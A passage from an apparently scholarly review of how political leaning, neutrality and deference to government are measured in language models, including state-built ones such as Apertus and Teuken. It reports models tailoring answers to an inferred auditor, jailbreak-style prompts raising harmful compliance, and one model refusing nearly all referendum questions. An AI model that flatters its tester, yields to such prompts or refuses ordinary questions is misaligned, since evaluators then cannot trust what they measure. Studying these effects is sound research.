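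When the researchers asked ChatGPT for the parties' views on equal educational opportunities, it gave nearly the same supportive answer for all of them. The trained model's answer for the centre-right FDP was that schools are the cantons' responsibility, and its answer for the right-wing SVP was that promoting low-achieving pupils is not the solution. Its answers for different parties had about half as many words in common as ChatGPT's did. The trained model scored 0.64 on MAUVE, an automatic measure of similarity to the candidates' real comments, compared with 0.24 for ChatGPT and 0.16 for GPT-4o. Human evaluators preferred its answers about 60% of the time, mostly for their accuracy, though the answers were often slightly less nuanced.

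Stammbach and colleagues also had GPT-4o combine the party answers into an overview, which brings their approach close to even coverage. On the minimum wage, this overview would include the fourth party's preference for negotiated pay, which a list of arguments for and against might miss. But it would leave out people whose view no party holds, and someone would have to decide which parties to include.

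### Constitutional values and the duty of the state

Some standards of neutrality treat certain values as settled. Fisher and colleagues wrote 48 test statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and held that models should answer them directly. GPT-4o did so 64.6% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints in 68.8% of its answers. GPT-4o also classified the answers, and a small human check found only 75% agreement.

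This standard only partly answers the question about the minimum wage. Article 23 of the Declaration gives everyone who works a right to "just and favourable remuneration", but a country could try to secure that through a statute or collective agreements.

States also have an older duty of impartiality, which takes several forms. Britain's Civil Service Code requires officials to serve governments of different parties equally well, and they carry out the policy of whichever government is in office. A model held to this standard would come close to deferring to the government. It would explain why the current government opposes a minimum wage and, after a change of government, why the new one supports it.

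Constitutional law sets other limits on what governments say. In 2018 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled against the education minister, Johanna Wanka, over a press release on the ministry's website that said the AfD party should be shown the red card. The court held that a government may explain and defend its policies, but that using official resources to attack a party violates political parties' right to equal opportunities.

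Swiss law requires the Federal Council, the national government, to inform voters objectively before a national vote and to set out the main positions taken in parliament. The council may still recommend a yes or a no, as long as it doesn't contradict parliament. A model that followed this practice could describe both sides fairly and then recommend how to vote, but OpenAI's test would probably penalise the recommendation as a personal opinion. American law leaves the government largely free to express its own views, although the First Amendment prohibits it from restricting other people's speech because of the views they express.

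Lawmakers and courts developed these duties for ministers and officials, so applying them to a language model requires inference. The case for doing so is strongest when a ministry or municipality runs a chatbot under its own name, because citizens could reasonably take the chatbot's attack on a political party as the authority's own statement. The case is weaker for Apertus, which is meant for others to adapt, and somewhere in between for GPT-NL, which will go to public services first. Public money alone is a weak reason to treat a model's answers as the state's, because states also fund universities without being responsible for every lecture.

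It also matters whether the duty concerns intentions or effects. The philosopher John Rawls, whom Fisher and colleagues quote, wrote that neutrality may mean the state does nothing "intended to favor" one comprehensive doctrine, or general view of life, over another. A duty based on intentions would not cover an outlook that GPT-NL picked up from council papers by accident, though it would affect users in the same way as a deliberate one.

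### Whether neutrality is possible

Fisher and colleagues argue that no model can be fully neutral. Neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance, which not everyone shares. Moderate views are also political positions. In an imaginary country, a low minimum wage might be a compromise, but some people would still oppose it. Nor could anyone verify complete neutrality, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and the intentions of the model's makers are hidden. Neutrality is also technically difficult because people produce and select the training data. Models also generate text partly at random, so even one that was neutral on average could give a slanted answer to a particular user.

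These arguments rule out perfect neutrality, but a model can still be made more neutral. Fisher and colleagues cite the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and propose eight ways to approximate it. Four apply to single answers: refusing, avoiding the question, presenting all reasonable views, and labelling an answer's bias. Three apply to a whole system, which can treat all users alike, mirror each user's views, or come with a public account of its leanings. The last is to have a variety of models with different leanings, though this offers little protection to someone who has to use a municipality's only chatbot.

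The experiment by Stray and colleagues supports the case that neutrality can be approximated, since balanced answers came closer to equal approval than most models' default answers. But the eight methods don't all approximate the same thing. A model can't treat all users alike and also mirror each user's views, and a refusal leaves out the viewpoints that a pluralist answer would include. Someone therefore has to choose a definition before anyone can measure progress toward it, as the Apertus team did with its charter and the American government did for the models it buys.

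## How political leaning and deference to government are measured

Most measurements of political leaning compare a model's answers with known positions, such as those of parties, candidates or voters. The comparison can mislead if the answers depend on how researchers ask the question, or if they match a party's positions for a reason other than political leaning, such as a tendency to answer no.

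### Political compass tests

The best-known measure is the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose one of four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The website then scores them from −10 to +10 on two axes, an economic one from left to right and a social one from libertarian to authoritarian.

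The website keeps its scoring formula secret, so Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, submitted 372 sets of random answers and inferred the weights from the scores. They found that 18 statements affect only the economic score, 43 affect only the social score, and one has no effect. Switching from one extreme answer to the other shifts the economic score by an average of 1.11 points for each economic statement, and the social score by 0.47 for each social one. A few answers about the economy can therefore change a model's economic score substantially.

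As with the scores of Faulborn and colleagues, a result near the centre can come from random answers as well as moderate ones. Debevc and colleagues tested eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models in 14 languages, using 300 combinations of wording, answer order and other settings. Most of the models leaned toward the libertarian left. The smallest, with 1 billion parameters, scored near the centre because half of its answers pointed toward the libertarian left and half away from it, as they would by chance. In the largest Gemma model, about 70% of answers pointed toward the libertarian left.

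The order of the answers can make a model appear to have a political leaning. A model that always picked the first option, "strongly disagree", would score 0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social one, which looks clearly authoritarian. Researchers can cancel this effect by running the test with the answers in both orders and averaging the results.

The statements in the Political Compass test have hardly changed since 2001, and the centre of its chart doesn't correspond to average opinion in any particular country. The test also can't detect deference to government, because its scores don't depend on who is in office.

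### Whether comparisons between models hold up

In an influential criticism of the test, *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that 10 of 12 earlier studies had used prompts that forced models to pick one of the four answers. Without such a prompt, even the most compliant of the ten models they tested failed to pick one for about a quarter of the statements. In 63% of the responses they examined that didn't pick an answer, the model gave arguments for both sides. Those responses are neutral by some definitions, and forcing a choice removes them.

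Small changes in wording also shifted the scores. GPT-3.5 scored −3.2 on the economic axis and −4.4 on the social axis when the researchers told it to "state" its opinion, but −1.5 and −1.9 when they asked how it "perceives" the statements. These positions are farther apart than the test's placements of Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. When GPT-3.5 and a Mistral model could answer in free text, they switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on about a third of the statements and never switched the other way.

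Defenders of the test reply that, despite this instability, researchers can still tell which of two models is further left, even if a model's exact position means little. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work by David Rozado, who found that models lean in the same direction on many different tests. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, cites a study by Sakhawat and colleagues in which the choice of model explained over 90% of the variation in scores, while phrasing explained less than 2%.

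That reply is less convincing when the language changes. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave the test to five models in English, Spanish and French. Four or five of the ten pairs of models changed order in Spanish or French, depending on the language and the axis. Some of these pairs had been close together, so a small shift was enough to reverse them. The paper also cites a study by Weeber and colleagues, which used 239 statements from voting advice questionnaires and found very few significant differences across five Western European languages. The problem may therefore be worse with some instruments than with others, but a ranking of GPT-NL and Apertus in English could not be assumed to hold in Dutch or German.

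Models also adapt their answers to whoever seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models 500 survey questions that divide American voters. When the models had no information about the asker, their answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70% to 77% of the questions.

| How the question began | Questions on which answers were closer to Democrats |
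|---|---|
| No introduction | 70% to 77% |
| "As a progressive Democrat" | 85% to 93% |
| "As a conservative Republican" | 14% to 43% |

On a smaller set of questions, Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear. When the asker gave no introduction, 75% of the time the models chose the answer that Democrats prefer. The researchers conclude that a single-prompt test partly measures how the model adapts to an imagined researcher, though they don't dismiss the left-wing leaning as an artefact. A test of a public-sector model could vary whether the question comes from a resident, an official or a campaigner.

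### Voting advice questionnaires

Voting advice questionnaires concern current policies and come with the parties' or candidates' own answers. Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, which a federal agency for civic education publishes before major elections, had 38 statements for the 2025 federal election. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, counted a yes as 0, neutral as 1 and a no as 2, and calculated

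alignment = (1/N) · Σ (1 − ½ · |A − B|),

where N is the number of statements, A is the party's answer to each one, and B is the model's. Identical answers count as 1 and opposite answers as 0. A neutral answer counts as half agreement with any party that takes a side, so a model that is always neutral doesn't come out closest to the centrist parties.

The researchers turned the alignments into an imaginary seat distribution in the Bundestag and calculated its average position, with 0% as the centre. Every model leaned left. The average lean was 9% for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, 14% for those with 32 billion and 22% for the largest. The real Bundestag leaned 37% to the right. But the calculation spaces five parties evenly from the Left to the AfD, which puts the Greens at 0%. A model that sided mainly with the Greens could therefore appear moderate.

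Translation changed the results here as well, moving a model's position by an average of 3.5 percentage points between German and English. One model, Simplescaling S1, gave 21 neutral answers in German and none in English.

Barmettler used Smartvote, the Swiss questionnaire, with 75 questions from the 2023 parliamentary election. The questions came with arguments for and against, all in German. Barmettler counted a yes as 100, "rather yes" as 75, "rather no" as 25 and a no as 0, and left out eight questions about budgets because they had a different format. The agreement between a model and a party is

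agreement = 100 · (1 − mean of (a_model − a_party)² / 100²).

The following invented example has three questions and two parties.

| Question | Model | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduce a minimum wage? | Yes (100) | Yes (100) | No (0) |
| Tax air travel? | Rather yes (75) | Rather no (25) | Rather no (25) |
| Enlarge the army? | Rather no (25) | No (0) | Yes (100) |
| **Average squared difference** | | 1,042 | 6,042 |
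| **Agreement** | | 89.6% | 39.6% |

For party A, the differences are 0, 50 and 25. Their squares are 0, 2,500 and 625, which average 1,042, or about 10.4% of 100². If the model and the parties could only answer yes or no, the model would agree with party A on two questions out of three (67%) and with party B on none. Squaring gives little weight to moderate differences, so percentages from the two scales aren't comparable.

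Barmettler compared 66 models with 184 members of the National Council, the lower house of the Swiss parliament. On a map based on the politicians' answers, all the models fell in a narrow cluster left of the parliament's average, closest to the Green Liberals and the centrist party Die Mitte. Their agreement scores were generally highest with the Social Democrats and Greens and declined toward the right, reaching their lowest with the right-wing SVP. Many models deviated from this order, most often by agreeing most with the Green Liberals. The leading models from different families also agreed with one another more than politicians from the same party did (92.3% versus 88.6%).

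### Votes on real Swiss referendums

Barmettler then tested whether these results predict how models vote on real proposals, using 48 federal referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026. Nine flagship models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, received the official information text and had to answer yes or no. The main comparison used only the short German summary. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to answer 98% of the time, which left eight models. Agreement with a party was the share of votes on which the model's answer matched the party's recommendation.

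| Average of the eight models | Smartvote | Referendums |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between a party's position, from left to right, and agreement with it | −0.77 | +0.34 |
| Agreement with the Social Democrats minus agreement with Die Mitte | +4 points | −22 points |

On Smartvote, the models agreed less with parties further to the right, but in the referendums their agreement was highest with parties in the centre. Five of the eight models agreed most with Die Mitte in the referendums, while Claude still agreed most with the Green Liberals. Average agreement was lower in the referendums than on Smartvote by 37 points for the Social Democrats and 33 points for the Greens, but by only 6 points for the centre-right FDP.

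Some of the fall comes from the change to a yes-or-no scale, as in the example above. The scale probably doesn't explain the shift to the centre. Squared differences favour parties with moderate answers, so dropping them should have hurt the centrist parties more than the others.

A model's position on Smartvote also did not predict whether it sided more with the Social Democrats or the SVP in the referendums (correlation −0.25, not significant). With only eight models, all in a narrow cluster on Smartvote, a moderate relationship could easily go undetected. There is stronger evidence that the group as a whole moved toward the centre.

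Barmettler suggests that models may agree with progressive principles but reject specific bills once the trade-offs are clear. Yet Smartvote also has specific questions, such as one about a minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month, and its prompts included arguments from both sides, which the short referendum summaries lacked. The Smartvote and referendum questions also covered different proposals. To isolate the effect of the format, researchers would have to present the same proposals in both formats.

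Another possible explanation is that the models memorised the referendum results. GPT-5.4's votes matched the popular result 97.9% of the time, and its training data probably included news about many of these referendums. Barmettler found no significant drop in matches for votes held after a model's release, but for some models there were only eight such votes. Barmettler argues that memorised results can't explain the shift toward the centre, but they could if the centrist parties were usually on the winning side.

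### The same ballot in four languages

Switzerland publishes its referendum texts in German, French, Italian and Romansh, so Barmettler could also test whether a model votes the same way in each language.

| Model | Same answer in every language | Yes votes, German | French | Italian | Romansh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% |
| Claude | 94% | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% |
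| Qwen | 83% | 45% | 52% | 51% | 46% |
| Grok | 83% | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% |
| DeepSeek | 81% | 54% | 60% | 56% | 58% |
| Command A | 77% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 54% |
| Llama | 58% | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% |
| Mistral | 50% | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% |

Grok's 83% is less impressive than it looks, because a model that answered no at random, but as often as Grok did, would give the same answer in all four languages about 61% of the time. Mistral's yes votes in Romansh should also be read with caution, because it refused to answer 42% of the time. Counting those refusals as no would put its share of yes votes at about 48%, still far above the 17% in German.

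The differences between German and French answers did not match the real voting gap between German-speaking and French-speaking cantons, so the models don't seem to have taken on the opinions of each language's speakers. The result is still awkward for a public service, because two residents who ask the same question in different official languages could get opposite answers.

### Agreement with parliamentary votes

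Parliamentary records supply many more test questions than a questionnaire does. For *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) collected motions from three countries and each party's vote on them. A motion is a formal proposal by a member of parliament that asks the government to act or expresses a view.

| Parliament | Motions | Parties | Highest agreement | Lowest agreement |
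|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, 2022–2024 | 2,701 | 15 | Socialist Party, Party for the Animals, GreenLeft–Labour, DENK | PVV, Forum for Democracy |
| Norway, 2018–2024 | 10,584 | 9 | Red, Socialist Left, Greens | Conservatives, Progress Party |
| Spain, 2016–2025 | 2,480 | 10 | Left-wing parties | People's Party, Vox |

The researchers removed each motion's preamble, because it usually argues for the proposal, and told the models to vote for or against what remained. In the Spanish test, the models could also abstain. The researchers tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and six open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They also tested a Norwegian and a Spanish model, each on its own country's motions. All these models are small or old by current standards, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

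The researchers also placed the models on a map of party positions from the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists rate European parties. They fitted a regression that predicts parties' ratings from their votes, then applied it to the models' votes. In the Netherlands, the models landed close to the centre-left economically but in the middle culturally, near the Christian democratic CDA. That seems to conflict with their high agreement with strongly progressive parties. One possible reason is that partly random votes pull a model toward the middle of the map, as random answers do on the political compass.

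When Chen and colleagues reworded the instructions, the smaller models changed some of their votes, while the two GPT models rarely did. But the pattern of agreement with the parties barely changed. This supports the view that broad comparisons can stay stable when the wording changes, at least with thousands of questions.

A model can agree with a party without sharing its views. A model that supports almost every motion will agree most with the parties that do the same, so researchers need to compare how often it votes in favour with how often each party does. A fair test of GPT-NL would also need motions from after its training, since its corpus includes papers of the Dutch House of Representatives.

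### Swapping names

Researchers can also keep the text the same and change only who it is about. Chen and colleagues told the models which party had proposed a motion, trying every party in turn, and compared the votes with those on the same motion without a party name. Their Entity Bias Index for a party x is

EBI(x) = 100 · (1/n) · Σ (R(x, i) − R(–, i)),

where n is the number of motions and R is 1 if the model votes for motion i and 0 if it votes against. The dash stands for the version without a party. If a model supports 600 out of 1,000 motions without a name and 520 when they appear to come from party x, the index is −8.

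Naming a right-wing conservative or far-right party reduced support most consistently, especially in Llama 3 and the GPT models. Other models reacted to party names in general: Llama 2 tended to become more supportive whichever Spanish party was named, while Mistral became less supportive for nearly every Norwegian party. An index for one party is therefore hard to interpret without the same model's results for the others.

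*Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu, 2025) reports the largest test of this kind. The researchers inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences from European news, such as "X has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict." Seven models then classified each sentence, in six languages, as positive, negative or neutral about the politician. With almost 25 million answers, the researchers could measure small effects.

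Since only the name changes, a consistent model would give each sentence the same label every time. The researchers measured departures from this with the average entropy of the labels,

inconsistency = (1/m) · Σ H, with H = −Σ p · log p,

where m is the number of sentences and p is the share of names that received a given label. H is 0 if every name gets the same label. With logarithms to base 2, it is 1 if half the names get "positive" and half get "neutral".

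All the models were inconsistent in every language. They judged sentences more positively when the politician named was left-wing, centre-left or centrist, and more negatively when the politician was from the right or far right. The effect was stronger in larger models, and stronger in English, French and Spanish than in Arabic, Chinese and Russian. Replacing the politicians with invented people of the same gender, age and country removed most of the political pattern. The models still judged sentences slightly more positively when they contained women's names, and more negatively when they contained Russian and other non-Western names.

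Name-swapping is closer to how models are really used, such as to sort news coverage, than asking a model for its opinion is. But it measures the associations a name carries, which may come from the tone of the news about that person. A model could label sentences about a far-right politician too negatively and still give answers that support some of the politician's policies.

### Telling deference from other tendencies

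The tests so far mainly measure partisan leaning. Swiss referendums can also help separate partisan leaning from deference to government and from preference for the status quo, because they put two kinds of proposal to voters: laws that parliament has passed, which the Federal Council recommends accepting, and popular initiatives, which it usually recommends rejecting.

| Proposal | Deferential model | Model that prefers the status quo | Partisan model |
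|---|---|---|---|
| New law with government support | Yes | No | Depends on the content |
| Initiative that the government opposes | No | No | Depends on the content |

The models Barmettler tested agreed with the Federal Council's recommendation on 48% to 89% of the votes. The highest figure came from DeepSeek, which agreed with the government on 89.1% of votes and with the centrist party Die Mitte on 88.4%. Barmettler interprets this as centrism, but it could also reflect deference to the government. Only votes on which the government and Die Mitte gave different advice could distinguish the two.

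The evidence for status-quo preference is better. In German, Grok rejected 45 of the 48 proposals (94%) and Mistral rejected 40 (83%). Grok rejected 91% of the 23 proposals that Barmettler classified as progressive and 94% of the 17 classified as conservative. Mistral rejected 78% and 88%, respectively. Neither difference was significant, so a left-wing or right-wing leaning doesn't explain the rejections.

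However, the models could just tend to answer "Nein". A real preference for existing rules should hold across languages, but Mistral supported most of the proposals it answered in Romansh. Grok rejected most proposals in all four languages, which is stronger evidence of a preference for the status quo. Even so, its share of yes votes rose from 6% to 25% when it received the full German text with both sides' arguments. Asking whether to keep the current law would be a useful check, because a yes would then preserve the status quo.

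The parliamentary benchmarks provide indirect evidence on deference. In the Netherlands and Norway, the parties that the models agreed with most were all outside government throughout the years covered, so the models weren't simply siding with whoever held office. In Spain, left-wing parties governed for much of the period, so agreement with them could reflect either a left-wing leaning or deference to government. The government changed during the period in all three countries, so researchers could check whether a model's agreement with each party changed when the government did.

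A recent American study also found no sign of deference. For *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot configurations from Mistral, Google and Anthropic to rate 40 presidential actions twice a day for 30 days. Ratings ran from −5 (most harmful to the country in the long term) to +5 (most beneficial). The average was +2.65 for the Obama administration's actions, +2.04 for Biden's, −0.67 for those of the first Trump administration and −2.95 for those of the second, which was in office at the time.

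All five configurations ranked the administrations in this order. When two configurations scored the same action on the same day, their scores had opposite signs in only 4.3% of comparisons. The ranking is therefore robust, but it may still be wrong or biased. The low scores could reflect a partisan leaning, the actual effects of the actions, or the choice of actions, which Vasilyev made with Claude's help. The scores do show that these chatbots didn't favour the American government in office.

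A more direct test would give a model the same proposal twice, with the government recommending a yes vote in one version and a no vote in the other. A deferential model would change its vote to match the recommendation. If it also did so when the recommendation came from a trade union or an employers' association, it would be following advice in general rather than deferring to the government in particular.

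## What tests of state-built models have found

Researchers have tested commercial models far more often than state-built ones. There seems to be no published test of which parties Apertus agrees with, although anyone can download the model. In the technical report on Apertus 1.5, EPFL and its partners describe roughly 50 tests, which cover subjects such as knowledge, mathematics, code, safety, social stereotypes and agreement with the charter, but not party positions. GPT-NL is still in closed testing, so outsiders can't easily test it. The clearest results for named models concern Germany's Teuken and Abu Dhabi's Falcon, and they come from large comparisons that were not designed to study state-built models.

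### Teuken

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models by having them describe 3,991 politically relevant people, such as Edward Snowden, rather than answer questionnaires. The prompts did not reveal that the researchers were looking for opinions. Each model then received its own description of each person in a new conversation and rated what the writer probably thought of that person, from "very negative" to "very positive". The researchers repeated this in each of the six official UN languages that a model supports.

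To turn the ratings into political positions, the researchers gave each person tags, such as support for the European Union or opposition to it. They adapted the 61 tags from a coding scheme for party manifestos. For each model and language, they averaged the ratings of everyone with a given tag. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these averages vary most. The first direction accounts for 54.7% of the variation and runs from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism. The second accounts for 11.3% and runs from criticism of China to support for a multipolar, free-market world order.

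Teuken was a clear outlier in French and Spanish, toward the progressive end of the first direction and the multipolar end of the second. Buyl and colleagues note that its developers designed it to reflect European values better than English-centred models do. This may be the closest published research has come to showing that a public project's aims are reflected in its model's answers.

The evidence is weak, however. The researchers don't single out Teuken's English results, though a stable European outlook should appear there too. Teuken has 7 billion parameters, the fewest of any model in the comparison whose size is known, and it rated its own descriptions, so an unusual score could come from poor rating or from unusual opinions. The researchers tested only the finished assistant, so the result can't be traced to pretraining or post-training, let alone to official text.

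### Falcon

Other studies have included Falcon. Faulborn and colleagues found that its assistant versions were further left than its base versions. Chen and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter version of Falcon3 on parliamentary motions, where it followed the general pattern of agreeing more with left-wing parties than with right-wing ones. Attaching any party's name to a Spanish motion made Falcon3 more supportive of it. They call this "broad deference", but it extends to opposition parties, so it differs from deference to government.

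Chen and colleagues also tested two models made for particular languages: NorskGPT on Norwegian motions and Aguila-7B, from the Catalan project Aina, on Spanish ones. Both voted much like the foreign models. When the motions carried party names, NorskGPT favoured the Socialist Left but penalised the far-left Red party and the Conservatives. Aguila's reactions were spread across most Spanish parties. The researchers found no sign that these local models had more affinity with domestic party families. But a model made for Norwegian may not have trained on much text from the Norwegian state, so the result is only weak evidence about the effect of official text.

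Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, tested two older Falcon models among 43 in total. They asked American survey questions on divisive subjects such as abortion and immigration, ten times each, and sorted the answers into pro-Democrat, pro-Republican and neutral. A model's score is

score = ((D − R) / N) · (1 − H / log₂ 3),

where D and R are the numbers of pro-Democrat and pro-Republican answers and N is the total. H is the entropy of the three categories, which can be at most log₂ 3. Suppose a model gives eight pro-Democrat answers and two neutral ones. The first part is 0.8, but H is 0.72, and this penalty for inconsistency reduces the score to 0.44.

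The 41 models with usable answers scored between −0.39 and 1.00 and averaged 0.23. The researchers classed 12 as centre-right, 19 as centre-left and 10 as left-leaning. For their regional comparison, they combined the two Falcon models with 17 Chinese ones because too few models came from the Middle East, so the regional results give almost no information about Falcon itself.

None of these three comparisons includes GPT-NL, EuroLLM, Salamandra, Minerva, SEA-LION or the Saudi model ALLaM.

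### Fit with users' culture, and safety

*Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested an argument often made by supporters of national models, that they will suit a country's citizens better than foreign ones. The study used a new dataset and a framework for extracting and evaluating the social and cultural elements of sovereign models, and also assessed their technical robustness. The models were useful for languages with little training text, but they did not always serve their target users well. The paper also warns that pursuing untested claims of cultural fit can lead people to underestimate qualities such as safety.

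For the Apertus technical report, bilingual raters scored translations from 0% to 100% without knowing which model had produced them. From German into Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh, the smaller Apertus 1.5 model scored 77.1%, EuroLLM's 22-billion-parameter model scored 3.5%, and Mistral's small model Ministral scored 0%. This is an advantage of a public project, since no company has much commercial reason to train a model for Romansh.

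On knowledge of the country itself, several foreign models did better than the larger Apertus.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | SwitzerlandQA | CulturalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 | 70 | 69.8% | 68.9% |
| EuroLLM | 22 | 66.3% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 | 74.2% | 82.6% |
| Gemma 4 | 31 | 77.8% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3.5 | 27 | 74.3% | 77.1% |

SwitzerlandQA tests knowledge about Switzerland, and CulturalBench covers cultures around the world. The Gemma and Qwen models are less than half the size of Apertus, so general ability apparently matters more on these tests than where a model was built. Like the European Commission's benchmark, both measure knowledge rather than outlook.

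Apertus had mixed safety results on HarmBench, which measures how often a model complies with harmful requests. The smaller Apertus 1.5 model complied with 26.5% of requests and the larger one with 29.1%, compared with 39.2% for Llama 3.3 and 1.6% for a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. The smaller Apertus model complied with 1.3% of direct requests, but with 31.5% of requests that used human-written prompts designed to get around its safeguards.

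### Whether a model's origin shows

Buyl and colleagues conclude that models reflect their creators' worldview. Western models described people associated with minority rights, equality and multiculturalism relatively favourably. Models from Arab countries were more critical of such people, and Russian models were more favourable to people with positive views of Russia or the Soviet Union. The researchers also compared American models in English with Chinese models in Chinese. The people the American models rated much more favourably were mostly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models favoured Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

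The last comparison changes both the language and the maker, so it can't separate their effects. The regional averages have a milder form of this problem, because the researchers tested each model only in the languages it supports. Models from the same country also differed widely. Among American models, Google's Gemini was more favourable to people with progressive values, and xAI's Grok to those who stress national sovereignty. Baidu's model was more favourable to China and Russia than Alibaba's, perhaps because Baidu aims mainly at Chinese users. Government influence can hardly explain differences between companies under the same government. The researchers did not try to identify the causes, because most developers publish too little about their models.

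In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral rate six leaders on the economy, international relations, human rights and the environment. DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping significantly higher than the other three models did, but it consistently rated Emmanuel Macron higher than Xi. Mistral, the French model, did not rate Macron higher than the others did. GPT-4o mini and Grok, both from American companies, rated Donald Trump negatively, though he was president when the study appeared.

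Whether DeepSeek favours its home country depends on the comparison. Chang and colleagues measure absolute bias by comparing one model's ratings of different leaders, and relative bias by comparing different models' ratings of the same leader. DeepSeek favours Xi only in the relative sense, meaning that it rates him more highly than other models do. The researchers attribute its high ratings of Western leaders to its training data, much of which is in English. But its reasoning about Xi routinely mentioned avoiding sensitive topics such as Taiwan and Xinjiang, which suggests that its developers added restrictions. A single rating combines these two influences, which can work in opposite directions.

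Other researchers found little or no effect of origin.

| Study | What the models did | Result on origin |
|---|---|---|
| Buyl and colleagues | Described political figures | Clear differences between regions, and within them |
| Chang and colleagues | Rated six leaders | DeepSeek relatively favourable to Xi; Mistral not to Macron |
| Peng and colleagues | Answered American survey questions | No significant link with partisan leaning |
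| Barmettler | Answered Swiss policy questions | All 66 models in one narrow cluster |

Much of this conflict comes from the choice of questions. Parties within a country disagree about minimum wages and abortion, while governments disagree about Hong Kong activists and Xi Jinping. A Chinese model may well answer the first kind of question much as an American one does. If developers or national media influence a model mainly on the second kind, a questionnaire about domestic issues will miss that influence. Peng and colleagues offer some support for this explanation. On less partisan subjects, such as climate change and foreign policy, models from China and the Middle East had different patterns of concern from American ones, though they could classify only 34 models, and one of their four groups had only five.

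The answer format could also matter. Barmettler and Peng and colleagues made models choose from fixed options, while Buyl and colleagues let them choose which facts about a person to mention. An open description leaves more room for a slant, but it also depends on a model's ability to rate its own text. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking the same models domestic and international questions in both formats, using only one language. The language needs to stay the same because Waight and colleagues found that a single model can answer differently in Chinese and English.

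None of the nine models in Barmettler's referendum test was Swiss, so the test couldn't show whether a Swiss public model would favour the Federal Council's recommendations. Even a firm link between a model's country and its outlook would not show that the model inherited that outlook from the institutions behind it. The link could come from the country's newspapers, users, laws or companies' commercial aims, without any text from a parliament or court.

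### Korean and American questions

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Polar*, examined whether a model's political leaning on one country's disputes carries over to another's. They wrote 1,004 test items from American political statements and 1,009 from South Korean ones, then translated each into the other language. Each item has a neutral opening and three possible endings. On labour law, for instance, one ending calls for stronger workers' rights, another calls for fewer restrictions on employers, and the third is unrelated.

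The models don't write an answer. Software computes how probable each model finds each ending y after the opening x, and divides by the ending's length L:

score(y) = log P(y | x) / L.

The ending with the highest score counts as the model's choice. The unrelated ending helps identify weak models that choose at random. The model isn't asked for an opinion, so refusals don't affect the result, and the method also works on base models. It requires access to a model's probabilities, which rules out most commercial chatbots.

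All 38 models leaned left on the American items, on both economic and social questions. On the Korean items, their average positions were close to the centre, with some models on each side, but they leaned right on the market economy and left on labour. The models moved toward the centre when the American items were translated into Korean, and to the left when the Korean items were translated into English.

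Fifteen of the models were specialised for Korean, from developers including SK Telecom and Naver. Their answers were similar to those of the other 23 models on American questions but differed more on Korean ones, especially about the market economy, trade and energy. Kim and colleagues suggest that training on more Korean text exposed these models to local ways of framing issues. Many of the models are built on global base models, which may explain the similar answers to American questions.

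This is better evidence of national influence than of state influence, because Korean text comes from every kind of writer. It also suggests that researchers who tested Apertus or GPT-NL with American questions in English could easily miss whatever is specifically Swiss or Dutch about the model. The probabilities are ambiguous, however, because a model may give an ending a higher probability when its wording is more familiar. Perplexity is hard to interpret as opinion for the same reason.

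### A test that could isolate inheritance

Comparisons of finished models can't isolate the influence of the institutions behind them, because the models differ in size, training text, post-training and developer all at once. Even a simple trait can be hard to trace. Apertus 1.5, unlike Apertus 1.0, sometimes identifies another provider as its creator, particularly in languages with less training text. The developers checked their post-training data and found no other provider's identity in it. They suspect the trait came from AI-written web pages or from reasoning examples generated by other models, and cite research in which models picked up a teacher model's traits from text with no visible sign of them.

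A controlled test could extend the Llama experiment of Waight and colleagues to official text. Researchers would continue the pretraining of one copy of a base model on that text, and of a second copy on the same amount of ordinary text, matched for language, subject, year and length. They would test both copies, put them through identical post-training and test them again. Let S be the percentage of answers with the trait in question, such as siding with the government's recommendation. At each point, the effect of the official text is

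E = S_official − S_ordinary.

Suppose the copy trained on official text sides with the government 58% of the time before post-training, and the other copy 46%. E is then 12 points. If post-training changes those figures to 51% and 48%, E falls to 3 points, a quarter of its original size. Users would encounter only the 3-point difference, but the 12-point figure is needed to show that the difference existed before post-training.

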